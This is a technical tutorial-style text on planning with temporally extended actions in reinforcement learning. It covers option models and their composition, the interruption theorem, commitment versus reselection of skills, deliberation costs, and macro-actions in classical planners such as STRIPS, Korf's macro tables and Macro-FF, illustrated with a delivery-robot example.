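Before the first sweep, every place except the charger has a value of 0. In the first sweep, the north door gets a value of 0.59 because A2 leads from it to the charger, and the atrium gets a value of 0.35 because B2 leads from it to the charger. The junction stays at 0 because no single option connects it to the charger. In the second sweep, the planner compares the two options available at the junction and picks A1, which has the higher value. A1 leads to the north door and is worth 0.59 × 0.59, which is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. B1 leads to the atrium and is worth 0.53 × 0.35, which is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19.

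Now someone locks the passage between the north door and the charger. The robot learns about this and removes A2 from its model. The planner starts again from the same initial values:

| Sweep | Junction, all options | North door, all options | Junction, without A2 | North door, without A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

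The north door no longer has an option that leads to the charger, so in the second sweep A1 is worth 0 and B1 is worth 0.19. The planner now picks B1. By the third sweep the north door has a value too, because from there the robot can run Return, B1 and B2, which take 21 steps in total and are worth 0.9²¹, or about 0.11. If the robot discovers the locked passage only when it gets to the north door, it will turn round, go back to the junction and take the other route.

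The robot did this without retraining any skill. Its remaining options have the same policies, termination conditions and models as the day before. The only changes are that the model has lost one entry and the planner has computed new values. If the robot has never run Return, B1 and B2 in that order, the result is a composed detour. The same models also work for a different goal. If someone moves the charger to the atrium, the planner gives the atrium a starting value of 1 and picks B1 from the junction, even when the north passage is open.

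The calculation assumes the robot already knows that A2 no longer works. A real obstruction might affect several options at once, because more than one could pass through the same spot. Precup and colleagues say that option models carry over to new tasks as long as the environment works the same way. Locking the passage breaks that condition for every option that uses it, but the models of the other options remain correct.

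### What correct models guarantee

Suppose the planner finds that the best sequence of options from the junction is worth 0.35. If its models are correct, the robot will average exactly that value by following the plan. Sutton and colleagues call this the *value achievement property*.

Precup and colleagues prove that the value the planner computes for each state equals the value the agent actually gets by following the plan. They consider the largest gap between these two values over all states. Following the plan from any state means running one option and then continuing with the plan from wherever that option ends. The model is correct about the option itself, so any gap at the start must come from a gap at the end, which the discount makes smaller. With a discount of 0.9, the largest gap can be at most 0.9 times its own size, so it must be zero.

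A second result is that a correct model of a single option never predicts more value than the agent could achieve. Running the option and then acting as well as possible is one way of behaving in the environment, so its value cannot exceed that of the best way of behaving.

The guarantee applies to the best plan the available options allow, which may fall short of the best possible behaviour. With only the hallway options, for instance, the agent in the four rooms had no reliable way to stop at a goal in the middle of a room. Adding the basic actions removes the shortfall but gives the planner more choices to evaluate. An agent can sometimes reduce the shortfall by interrupting an option before it ends.

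One navigation system found routes about 7% longer than the shortest possible, which gives an idea of how large the shortfall can be in practice. *ATOM* (Yao and Tsiotras, 2026) tested the system's planner on a simulated office with 9 rooms and 492 places within them. For each new start and goal, the planner used A\* to search for a sequence of options, each of which led from one room to the next. The system computed an option's policy the first time a route needed it and then stored it, so the policies came from solving small planning problems, not from trial and error. In ten trials of 500 journeys each, the system solved about 17 such problems per trial. It reused a stored policy for 98.0% of the moves between rooms, but still worked out the order of rooms afresh for every journey.

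Some of that 7% came from the planner rather than the limits of the options. The planner gave each move between rooms a single cost, averaged over the robot's possible starting places, so its prediction for a particular journey could be wrong. Sutton and colleagues point out that planners that group states in this way generally cannot guarantee the value they compute. *Learning Abstract World Model for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) describes a way to learn groupings that keep the loss within a known limit.

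The time saved also depends on the method used for comparison. The system used 97.5% less planning time than a method that computed a complete policy for the building on every journey. But in a building of this size, it saved little time over an ordinary A\* search without options. A\* over all 492 places took 0.144 seconds for all 500 journeys, and the system with stored options took 0.122 seconds.

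Planning can also suffer when a skill fits the task poorly. Sutton, Machado and colleagues tested a planner in a two-room grid with a penalty of 1 for each step in an area between the start and the doorway. One option took the shortest path to the doorway, through the penalty area. Another had learned to reach the doorway while avoiding penalties. The planner had accurate models and could also use the basic actions, and it eventually found the best route with either option. Compared with using basic actions alone, it found that route much faster with the option that avoided penalties, but more slowly with the shortest-path option.

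The option that went round had been trained on the task's own rewards, so it already contained part of the solution. A planner does not have to use every trained skill in its library, and the best plan did not use the shortest-path option, which had learned to do something the task penalized.

### When the models are only approximately right

Learned models contain errors, and the value achievement property does not cover them. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, calculate how much value an agent can lose by planning with inexact models. Their limit on the loss has one term for errors in the predicted reward and another for errors in the predicted path. The reward term is

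$$\frac{\zeta_R}{1 - \gamma_I}$$

where ζ_R is the largest error in the predicted reward of any option and γ_I is the largest total discount that the inexact model assigns to an option. If every option lasts one step and the discount is 0.9, the formula multiplies the reward error by 10. If every option lasts at least 5 steps, it multiplies the error by about 2.4 at most, because the planner needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time.

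However, longer options do not always give a smaller loss, because each prediction covers more time and may be less accurate. Klissarov and colleagues similarly note that errors in learned models build up when a planner chains many one-step predictions, and that option models shorten the chain but can develop errors of their own over long time spans.

Khetarpal and colleagues also propose that an agent learn which options are likely to achieve their purpose in which states, and build models only for those. For example, an empty taxi doesn't need to predict what would happen if it tried to drop off a passenger. In a simulated taxi task, their agent needed less experience and performed better in the end. But the planner can't compare options that the agent hasn't modeled, so if the agent is wrong about which options can work, it may never consider a route that was open to it.

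### Building option models out of other option models

Two options in a row behave like one longer option. Precup and colleagues prove that a planner can compute the model of the longer option from the models of its parts. If option *a* runs first and option *b* runs next, the combined model is:

$$r^{ab} = r^a + P^a r^b \qquad\qquad P^{ab} = P^a P^b$$

Here *r* lists an option's expected reward from each state, and *P* is the table of its end-state predictions, with a row for each starting state and a column for each end state. The first formula takes the reward expected during *a* and adds the reward expected during *b*, weighted by where *a* is likely to end and how long it takes. The second chains the two options' end-state predictions.

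In the charger example, A1's entry for the north door and A2's entry for the charger are both 0.59. Multiplying them gives 0.35, the entry for a single 10-step option from the junction to the charger. If the robot also expected a reward of 0.5 while running A2, the combined model would show a reward of 0.59 × 0.5, or about 0.30, from the junction. The combined model has the same form as any other option model, so the planner can combine it with further options in the same way.

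Silver and Ciosek use this property to build skills during planning. They describe earlier methods as working in two stages, one that constructs option models without using them and another that uses the models without changing them. Their own method does both at once. The researchers give it models of the basic actions and a list of subgoals, which includes the overall goal. For each subgoal *g*, it keeps a model *M*_g of the best option found so far and improves it with the update:

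$$M_g \leftarrow \underset{O,\,B}{\arg\max}\; O\,B\,G_g$$

*O* can be any basic action model or any option model that the method has built so far, including *M*_g itself. *B* is a choice between stopping after *O* and continuing with *M*_g. *G*_g gives the value of each possible end state for the subgoal. In each state, the method tries every combination of *O* and *B* and keeps the one with the highest value. Because a model can be applied after itself, an option that covers 4 steps can grow to cover 8, then 16.

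They tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The subgoals were to get each disc onto each peg. In one version every move worked as intended, and in the other each move had a 40% chance of turning into a different legal move, chosen at random. The table compares planning with basic actions alone, planning in two separate stages, and building option models out of one another.

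| Puzzle | Measure | Basic actions | Two stages | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 discs, reliable moves | Iterations | 4,096 | 1,142 | 13 |
| 12 discs, reliable moves | Updates per state | 4,096 | 6,926 | 272 |
| 8 discs, unreliable moves | Iterations | 763 | 335 | 54 |
| 8 discs, unreliable moves | Updates per state | 10,059 | 19,200 | 6,858 |

When moves were reliable, an extra disc roughly doubled the number of iterations needed to plan with basic actions but added only one when planning with composition. This is because the player moves 12 discs by moving the top 11 out of the way, moving the largest disc, and then moving the 11 back on top of it. Once the planner has models for moving 11 discs, it can treat each of those long sequences as a single step.

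Counting iterations overstates composition's advantage, because each iteration of composition updates models for many subgoals. Composition still needed only about a fifteenth as many updates per state as basic actions in the reliable puzzle, but about two thirds as many in the unreliable one. Each update also took more computation, since it rewrote a whole row of predictions instead of a single value. The two-stage method needed more updates per state than basic actions in both puzzles.

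In the four-rooms planning runs, the skills were ready before planning began and the planner only chose their order. In the Tower of Hanoi, the method started with models of single moves and a list of subgoals the researchers had chosen, and worked out the longer skills as it planned. Storing these models as tables is practical only when the number of states is limited. For larger problems, *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) applies planning with option models to whole pretrained policies, treating each one as an option that stops after a random number of steps.

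A planner can also store the models it has combined, which saves computation, but the stored models can become outdated. Suppose the delivery robot has stored A1 and A2 as one 10-step option, and someone locks the passage. If the robot removes only A2, the planner will still rate the combined option at 0.35 and send the robot to the locked passage, so the robot has to remove every stored model that includes A2. Storing models can also change how the planner finds a detour. Once it has worked out the sequence of Return, B1 and B2 and stored it as a single option, it only has to choose that remembered route the next time, rather than compose it again.

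## Interrupting a skill before it ends

In the charger example, the robot finds out about the locked passage either before it leaves the junction or when it reaches the north door. It could also find out on the way, perhaps by radio, while the option that takes it to the door is still running. The option still works, because the way to the door is clear, but the door no longer leads to the charger, so the robot would do better to turn back at once.

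### Commitment and reselection

An agent that *commits* runs each option until the option's termination condition stops it, then chooses again. An agent that *reselects* can switch options while one is running. Klissarov and colleagues describe a scale between the two, on which the agent checks every *k* steps whether to replace the current option. The agent reconsiders at every step when *k* is 1 and commits when *k* equals the option's full length.

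The planner affects behaviour only when it makes a choice. Between choices, an agent committed to an option follows that option's trained behaviour, even if it no longer serves the goal. A robot heading for the north door will still steer round a chair in the corridor, but it does so to reach that door. The option's termination condition catches only the failures that someone built in or that training covered. A robot that keeps driving toward a useless door may therefore have searched properly at the junction but not searched again since.

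### The interruption theorem

Sutton and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. While option *o* is running, the agent compares two values at its current state *s*. *Q*(*s*, *o*) is the value of finishing the option and then choosing as usual. *V*(*s*) is the value of stopping now and choosing afresh. The agent interrupts the option when

$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

Suppose the robot hears about the locked passage after 2 of the 5 steps to the north door, and can start the Return option anywhere in the corridor. If it finishes its current option, it takes 3 more steps to the door and then 21 back through the junction and the atrium to the charger. The value of this 24-step route is 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08. If it turns round now, it takes 2 steps to the junction and 16 more to the charger, for a value of 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.15. Under the rule, it turns round, which saves 6 steps.

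Sutton and colleagues prove that an agent using this rule does at least as well, from every state, as an agent that chooses options in the same way but follows each one until it ends. It does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of going on to interrupt an option.

The proof begins with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and must commit to all the later ones. It interrupts only when choosing a new option is worth more than continuing, and otherwise acts as it would have under commitment, so permission to interrupt the first option cannot lower the agent's value. The same argument applies to the second option, the third and so on. In the limit, the agent may interrupt any option, and its value is still at least as high as under commitment.

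Sutton and colleagues call the improvement "nearly free". The planner has already computed the values, and comparing them at each step takes far less work than computing them. The agent doesn't have to check in every state, because the proof also covers agents that interrupt in only some of the states where they could.

The theorem assumes that the values are correct and the options and the policy for choosing among them stay fixed. It also covers only switches made according to the rule. An agent that chooses partly at random, and chooses again at every step regardless of the values, could drop a good option for a worse one.

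A robot that switches skills partway through one is searching at that moment only if it uses its models to compare results, rather than just looking up stored values. The same is true of any other choice between options.

### Cutting corners

Sutton and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses an open area in steps of length 0.01 and has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. It has seven options, each of which heads straight for one landmark and works only within a certain distance of it. One landmark is at the goal. If the agent must finish each option before starting another, it has to touch every landmark on its route and needs at least 600 steps. With interruption, it turns toward a later landmark as soon as switching has a higher value, and it needs 474 steps. The best possible path takes 425, so interruption removes nearly three quarters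 of the excess.

In the second task, the agent pushes a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1. The other brings it to rest at position 2, but can start only beyond position 0.5. An agent that must finish the first option before switching almost stops the mass at position 1, then speeds it up again, and takes over 200 steps to complete the task. An agent that interrupts the first option can switch while the mass is still moving and finishes in 121 steps.

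In both tasks, interruption helps because the options' stopping points are badly placed for the goal, not because anything unexpected happens. A change of course mid-skill is therefore not necessarily a response to an obstacle. The path that cuts the corners comes from comparing values that the planner computed for an agent that finishes every option it starts, not from training on that path.

An agent that never follows an option for more than one step can still benefit from long options, because they speed up the planning that produces its values.

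### What the chooser was trained for

Interruption changes how an agent uses its policy for choosing skills, but not the policy itself. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the loss caused by committing to skills when the agent acts from the loss caused by having trained that policy for an agent that commits.

They demonstrate both in a small grid world with a solid block in the middle and a corridor on either side. The agent starts near the bottom right corner and has to reach the top left corner, with a reward of −1 per step. Each of its skills takes it to a square five moves away.

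The left-hand route takes 12 steps. When the agent enters the bottom left corner, there is a 50% chance that it is carried two squares up the corridor. A committed agent still needs 12 steps when this happens, because its current skill leads to the square it has just skipped, so the agent goes back down to reach it. An agent that reselects its skill continues upward and finishes in 10 steps, so it averages 11 steps overall.

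The right-hand route is longer, at 14 steps, but the bottom right corner is one step from the start. Entering it gives the agent a 50% chance of landing at the far end of the right-hand corridor, 5 steps from the goal. An agent that reselects can step out of the corner and back in until it lands there, which takes 2 extra steps on average, so its average total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps. A committed agent always needs 14 steps on this route, because after a jump it walks four squares back to the square it was heading for.

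The table shows the average return, which is minus the number of steps, for each combination of training and execution.

| Chooser trained for | Agent commits | Agent reselects at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | −12 | −11 |
| Reselection | −14 | −8 |

With the chooser trained for commitment, the agent loses 1 step by committing, which is the kind of loss the interruption theorem addresses. It loses another 3 because its chooser selects the left-hand route, which suits an agent that commits but not one that can use the jump on the right. Reconsidering at every step does not recover those 3 steps, because the agent is still using a policy trained for commitment. The lowest return, −14, comes from giving a committed agent the chooser trained for reselection.

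### Tests with random displacement

Liu and Jing then measured both losses in agents that learned their skills using option-critic, which trains the options, their stopping rules and the values for choosing among them from the same reward. The agents moved around a four-room grid in which some moves failed. In some versions a failed move took the agent to a neighbouring square, and in others it could take the agent anywhere in the grid.

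In all twelve combinations of error type, error rate and number of options, the same trained agents needed fewer steps on average when they reselected at every step. Training the chooser for reselection reduced the average further in every combination. With eight options and a one in three chance of a jump to a random square, agents that committed to each option averaged 131 steps. Reselection reduced this to 105, and training the chooser for reselection reduced it to 69. Results varied a good deal between agents, especially with four options, so their consistent direction is more informative than any single figure.

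The agents that did best with reselection had run each skill to its end while gathering experience. In the two settings that Liu and Jing compare in detail, agents that reselected from the start of training learned less well. Finishing each skill takes an agent to places it would rarely reach if it switched constantly. It also gives each skill complete runs to learn from, whereas an interrupted skill's record contains actions that another skill chose.

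A test with a simulated four-legged robot is closer to the case of a blocked corridor. The robot's upper level sets a nearby position as a subgoal, and its lower level moves the joints to get there. At every tenth step, the robot had a 10% chance of jumping to another place on the map. With the same trained policies, it reached its goal in 49% of runs when it committed to its subgoals and in 72% when it reselected them at every step. In one recorded run, a jump at step 10 left the committed robot almost motionless until step 23. Liu and Jing suggest the lower level could not act effectively on a subgoal that was suddenly so far away. With reselection, the upper level set a new subgoal within reach.

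Without the random jumps, reselection raised the robot's success rate only from 92% to 94%. Gains in two other robot tasks were also about 2 or 3 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. Reselection helped substantially only when something happened that the current subgoal did not allow for. The robot's upper level was a trained policy, though, so its recovery shows that it chose again from its new position, but not whether it compared alternatives.

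### When reselecting at every step is best

Liu and Jing prove that choosing a skill again at every step is at least as good as any other schedule, provided two conditions hold. With the skills held fixed, the chooser must be optimal for the way the agent originally ran them. The hierarchy must also either have only two levels or let the top level make every choice a lower level can.

If the top level chooses optimally and can choose anything a lower level can, returning control to it cannot make the outcome worse, because it will pick the best of the available options.

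In a deeper hierarchy, the top level may be able to reach a useful skill only through a middle level that has its own reward. Liu and Jing give a counterexample in which reselecting from the top lowers the value of the overall task. A three-level delivery robot could run into the same problem. Suppose its top level chooses a wing of the building, its middle level chooses a corridor and was rewarded in training for avoiding people, and its bottom level drives. The robot is halfway down the main corridor, the quickest way to its charger, when some people appear ahead. They would hardly slow it down, so finishing the corridor is best for the overall task. But if the top level takes control again, it can only choose the same wing, not the corridor, and the middle level now picks a long way round.

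Even with two levels, the result assumes that the upper-level policy is optimal. Liu and Jing warn that reselecting skills can make an agent perform worse if this policy is still far from optimal, and suggest that such an agent should learn when to interrupt a skill.

### The cost of reconsidering

An agent that learns its own stopping rules has little reason to continue an option if there is no penalty for reconsidering, because the best available choice is always worth at least as much as the current option. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained option-critic agents on Atari games and found that without such a penalty, the options soon lasted only one step each.

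Harb and colleagues therefore added a *deliberation cost*, written η, which the agent pays each time it stops an option to choose again. Choosing can mean running a large network or a simulation, while following an option that is already running is cheap. With the cost included, stopping pays only when

$$V(s) - Q(s,o) > \eta$$

In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, agents trained with this cost kept the same option along a path and ended it mainly at intersections, where they had a decision to make. One setting of the cost raised scores in all four games tested, but some other settings lowered scores in individual games.

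A fixed cost delays useful switches as well as pointless ones. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) instead ties persistence to how much the agent would lose by switching:

$$y(s,o) = \max\left\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\right\}$$

This target is how much more the current option is worth than the best alternative, or 0 if it is worth less. If the robot's corridor option is worth 0.43 and the best alternative is worth 0.15, the target is 0.28, which encourages the robot to continue. Once the locked passage lowers the corridor option's value to 0.08, the target is 0 and gives the robot no incentive to continue.

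Learned stopping rules may add little. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) compared ordinary option-critic agents with agents that had to stop their option after every step. In a four-room grid with a cost for each step, agents with eight options needed about 117 steps with learned stopping rules and 122 without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the only reward was at the goal, learned rules helped agents with two options but hurt agents with eight.

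### Values that miss the change

The interruption rule depends on the accuracy of the values that the agent compares. Suppose the delivery robot's camera detects the locked passage, but the robot doesn't update its option models or stored values. Two steps into the corridor, it still values its current option at 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, because it expects to reach the charger in 8 steps. Turning back is worth 0.15, so it carries on. At the north door it picks the option that leads through the passage, and it keeps picking that option at the lock. Checking at every step wouldn't help, because each check would use the same outdated models and values.

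The robot may be comparing routes correctly but with out-of-date values, so its failure to turn back doesn't prove that it is only repeating what it learned in training. To turn back, it has to connect what the camera sees to the options that depend on the passage, then recompute their values.

A learning agent can also get stuck with a wrong value estimate because the interruption rule prevents it from collecting the evidence that would correct the estimate. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing construct a case with two options. The better one gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the worse one always gives 0.5. The agent first tries each option twice. With probability 1/16, the better option gives 0 both times, and the agent then estimates its value at 0 and the other's at 0.5.

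The agent's chooser adds a bonus to the estimated values of rarely tried options, so it eventually proposes the better option again, even though that option's estimate is too low. But the interruption rule compares the estimates without the bonus, so the agent continues with its current option and never tries the better one again. If the agent had to stop after every step and follow the chooser's proposal, it would soon correct the low estimate. Leaving out the bonus can help when the current option really is the best, because the agent avoids trying worse ones. But a delivery robot that twice found the atrium shut could keep avoiding it long after it had reopened.

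## Macro-actions with search and without it

A macro-action, or *macro*, is a fixed sequence of basic actions, so unlike an option it cannot respond to what happens while it runs. This doesn't matter in puzzles, or in the many planning problems where each action always has the effect the model predicts. Planning programs have stored macros since the early 1970s. Some search over them as extra moves, while others arrange them so that solving a problem takes no search.

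### A robot that stored its plans

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a mobile robot that pushed boxes around an area with seven rooms and eight doors. Its planner, STRIPS, had a description of what must be true before the robot can take each action and what the action makes true or false. STRIPS looked for an action that would bring the goal closer, treated that action's conditions as a new subgoal, and repeated the process. When several actions looked relevant, it explored them as branches of a tree.

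After STRIPS solved a problem, the system generalized the solution by replacing the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes with variables. In the first problem, the robot had to push two boxes together and then enter the next room. The stored plan worked for any two boxes in the same room as the robot, and for any open door out of that room.

STRIPS kept each plan in a *triangle table*, which records the facts that each step produces and the later steps that depend on them. From this table it could work out what had to be true for the robot to start at any step. It could also drop steps that a new task did not need. For a task that only required moving between rooms, it left out the part of a stored plan that pushed boxes.

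Fikes and colleagues gave the robot five problems in a row, with and without its stored plans, and counted the nodes in the planner's search tree:

| Problem | Actions in the plan, with stored plans | Nodes without stored plans | Nodes with stored plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 33 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 51 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | No solution | 14 |

The problems were designed to show different uses of stored plans, so the savings may not be typical. But STRIPS was clearly still searching. For the fifth problem it chose a stored plan that would push two pairs of boxes together, found that the robot was in the wrong room to start it, and chose another stored plan to get the robot there. It had never used the two plans together.

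A companion program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out a plan. PLANEX looked for the latest step whose conditions held and continued from there, so it could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. In one run, the robot had to go from one room through a second into a third, but in the second room it found a box blocking the door to the third. PLANEX then filled in the general plan's variables differently, which sent the robot from the second room through a fourth into the third.

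The stored plan did not specify the route for this detour, so PLANEX had to find rooms and doors that met the plan's conditions. It kept a tree of possible choices so that it could back out of one that failed. This was a small search over which rooms and doors to use, since the stored plan already set the order of the steps. If the only way round had needed more doors than the stored plan contained, STRIPS would have had to plan again.

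### Korf's macro table

Stored plans reduced the amount of search STRIPS had to do. In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) set out to build a set of macros complete enough that a program using it would not need to search. One of his examples is the eight puzzle, a 3 × 3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one blank space. A player slides tiles into the blank to reach a goal arrangement, which in Korf's version has the numbers running clockwise round the edge from the top left corner and the blank in the centre.

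A player who positions the tiles one at a time usually has to disturb the ones already in place to position the next. Korf's macros may disturb them too, but each macro puts them back before it ends.

The program completes the subgoals in a fixed order, placing the blank first and then tiles 1 through 6. Tiles 7 and 8 need no subgoals of their own, because in any solvable puzzle they are correct once the others are. The macro table has a column for each subgoal and a row for each position in the frame. Each entry holds a sequence of moves that brings the column's piece home from that position and leaves all the earlier pieces where they belong.

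To solve a puzzle, the program follows these steps:

1. It finds the blank, looks up its position in the first column and runs the moves stored there, which bring the blank to the centre.
2. It finds tile 1, looks up its position in the second column and runs those moves. Tile 1 is now in its corner and the blank is back in the centre.
3. It does the same for each remaining tile up to tile 6. If a tile is already home, the entry is empty and the program moves on.

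Suppose the blank and tiles 1 and 2 are in place, and tile 3 is in the middle of the bottom row. The entry for this case has 12 moves that slide tile 1 down and tile 2 left to make room, bring tile 3 up the middle column and across to the top right corner, and then slide tiles 2 and 1 back.

These 12 moves work wherever tiles 4 to 8 happen to be, which is why the table can be small. The number of possible puzzles is the *product* of the number of positions each piece could be in when its turn comes:

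$$9 \times 8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 181{,}440$$

The number of stored macros is only a *sum*. Each column needs one macro for every position except home:

$$8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35$$

Korf proves that such a table exists whenever the pieces can be ordered so that the effect of a move on any piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. Any order works for a Rubik's Cube, but in the eight puzzle the blank has to come first, because a tile can move only if the blank is next to it.

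| Puzzle | Possible states | Stored macros | Average solution from the table | Average solution by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 181,440 | 35 | 39.78 moves | 38 moves |
| Rubik's Cube | About 4 × 10¹⁹ | 238 | 86.38 moves | 125 moves |

The human figure for the eight puzzle comes from an experiment with ten people, and the figure for the cube comes from Korf's informal survey of ten people who could solve it. Someone who saw only the moves would have little reason to think the program was doing less than the people.

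### Where the search took place

Korf states that solving a puzzle with the table "involves no search". The program has only one entry to use at each stage, so it does not meet the first condition of the working definition, which requires alternatives.

The search took place earlier, when a separate program built the table. The program started from the solved puzzle, tried sequences of moves in order of length, and checked which pieces each sequence left in place. If a sequence leaves the blank and tiles 1 and 2 in place but moves tile 3, the same moves in reverse will bring tile 3 back. The program stored the reversed sequence in tile 3's column, unless it already had a shorter one. A single search filled the whole table because the program could store useful sequences for every column as it found them.

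This search would have had to go too deep for Rubik's Cube, so the program built longer macros by joining shorter sequences that fitted together. It filled the table in less than 15 minutes on a computer of the time. Korf estimated that an exhaustive search for the solution to one scrambled cube, at a million turns per second, would take an average of 700,000 years.

Korf also proposed running the two programs together, so that the learning program starts only when the solver needs a macro that the table lacks. The combined program would search for a macro the first time it was needed for a tile in a given position and look it up the next time, though the moves could be identical both times.

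If someone rearranges the tiles halfway through, the program can go back to the first column of the table and still solve the puzzle. But the table holds only one sequence for each case, so if that sequence needs to move a jammed tile, the program cannot search for another. Similarly, a delivery robot with a table of directions could find its charger from anywhere in the building, even if someone carried it to another floor that the table covered, but it would stop if furniture blocked the corridor.

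The table is also specific to one goal state. To reach a different arrangement of tiles, the program first solves the puzzle as usual. It then finds the moves that would solve the puzzle from the desired arrangement, and runs them backward. This method reaches the new goal without comparing any alternatives, but it roughly doubles the length of the solution and requires every move to be reversible.

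### Adding macros to a search

Planners that still search can consider macros alongside the basic actions. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023), a systematic review, explains that a macro can be written in the same form as an ordinary action, with its own conditions and effects, so the planner's code doesn't need to change.

*Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2005) extended an existing planner, FF, with macros learned from practice problems. In one of its two methods, the system solved each practice problem without macros and took pairs of consecutive actions from the solution as candidates. In a task about observation satellites, for example, turning toward a target and then taking a picture made a natural pair. The system then solved the problem again with each candidate in turn and ranked the candidates by how much they reduced the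 search.

On a new problem, the improved planner first examined the states it could reach by running a macro, then those it could reach with single actions. It never removed a basic action from consideration, so macros could not rule out a solution, though the planner could still run out of time or memory before finding one. On 48 problems about a communication protocol, FF with some engineering improvements solved 13 without macros and 12 more with them. On 50 problems about pumping liquids through pipelines, it solved four more problems with macros but failed on three it had solved without them.

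Macros can also change a planner's estimate of its distance from the goal. FF estimates this distance by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never make anything false. Unloading a crate from a truck makes a hoist busy, and putting the crate down makes the hoist free again. The easier version leaves out both changes. If one macro does both actions, the hoist is free before and after, so the easier version leaves out less. Stored sequences can therefore guide a search as well as shorten it, as Bushnaq argued about stored solutions in general.

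Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, chose their macros for this purpose. Their planner estimated the distance to the goal by counting the parts of the puzzle that differed from it, and always continued from the state with the lowest count. This count is a poor guide on Rubik's Cube, because a single turn changes 20 of the 48 coloured squares in their simulator. A turn that puts one piece in place usually displaces several others. Korf had found the same problem with a smaller cube, where none of the four such estimates he tested had any positive correlation with the true distance to the solution.

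Allen and colleagues looked for *focused* macros, which leave most of the puzzle unchanged once they finish. One macro on the cube swaps three edge-corner pairs and disturbs nothing else. To find such macros, their program tried sequences of moves from a random state, without a goal, and kept the ones that changed the least. They compared focused macros with an equal number of random macros of the same length. The planner could always use the basic moves too.

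| Puzzle | Moves available | States the planner examined | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen puzzle | Basic moves only | 30,840 | 100% |
| Fifteen puzzle | With 192 random macros | 72,542 | 100% |
| Fifteen puzzle | With 192 focused macros | 4,952 | 100% |
| Rubik's Cube | Basic moves only | Over 2 million | 0% |
| Rubik's Cube | With 576 random macros | Over 2 million | 0% |
| Rubik's Cube | With 576 focused macros | 171,331 | 100% |

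Finding the cube macros took up to a million further calls to the simulator, but the program had to do this only once because the macros also worked for other goals. When Allen and colleagues replaced the solved cube with randomly chosen goal states, the planner searched again for each goal using the same macros. It still succeeded every time, examining about 153,000 states on average.

Korf's program and the planner of Allen and colleagues both solve Rubik's Cube with a few hundred stored sequences, many of which move a few pieces and restore the rest. They differ in how they choose a sequence. Korf's program uses the position of the next piece to look up a single entry in its table. The planner has no such lookup table, so it tries sequences in its simulator and compares the resulting states with the goal. It meets all four conditions of the working definition.

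Searching did not give the planner shorter solutions. They averaged 378 basic moves, against about 60 for people who solve cubes at speed and 86 for Korf's table. Korf counted a half turn as one move, which favours his figure, but his average would still be much lower if every half turn counted as two. Allen and colleagues designed their planner to find some solution quickly, not a short one. A short solution is therefore poor evidence that a program searched for it.

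### The utility problem

Macros shorten plans, but they also add choices. Suppose the delivery robot can move in four directions and its charger is eight moves away. There are 4⁸, or 65,536, sequences of eight moves. If the robot also has four macros, it has eight choices at every point:

| Choices at each point | Choices in the plan | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (basic moves only) | 8 | 65,536 |
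| 8 (with four macros) | 4 | 4,096 |
| 8 (with four macros) | 6 | 262,144 |
| 8 (with four macros) | 8 | 16,777,216 |

If the macros cut the plan to four choices, the planner has a sixteenth as many sequences to consider as it would without them. If they cut it only to six, it has four times as many. On a journey where no macro helps, it has 256 times as many, because it still has to consider the extra choices.

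In general, suppose there are *b* basic actions and *m* macros, and the macros reduce the number of choices in the plan from *d* to *d′*. An exhaustive search gets smaller only if

$$(b+m)^{d'} < b^{d}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{d'}{d} < \frac{\ln b}{\ln (b+m)}$$

With four actions and four macros, the plan has to shrink to less than two thirds of its original length. With 60 macros, it has to shrink to less than one third.

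This is a version of the *utility problem*, a name that Botea and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Steven Minton. His *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* (1988) discusses learned rules that guide a search. Such rules are worth keeping only if their total benefit outweighs the total time spent checking whether they apply. Macros also take time to check, because a planner has to test whether it can run each one in the current state.

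The arithmetic applies to a planner that tries everything, and a good estimate of distance to the goal can change the result. In the fifteen puzzle, random and focused macros added the same number of choices. Random macros more than doubled the number of states the planner examined, while focused macros cut it to about a sixth. But in Depot, a task about moving crates with trucks and hoists, Allen and colleagues found that focused macros lowered the share of problems solved from 74% to 60%.

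Planners therefore have to be selective about what they store. Fikes and colleagues warned that a system that kept every plan could end up with too many to handle, and theirs deleted any plan that a newer one contained. After the five box-pushing problems, two plans remained. MORRIS, a program Minton (1985) describes in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, saved a piece of a plan only if it recurred often or helped with a difficult subproblem. Botea and colleagues went further in the method that writes macros as ordinary actions, keeping only two macros of two steps each.

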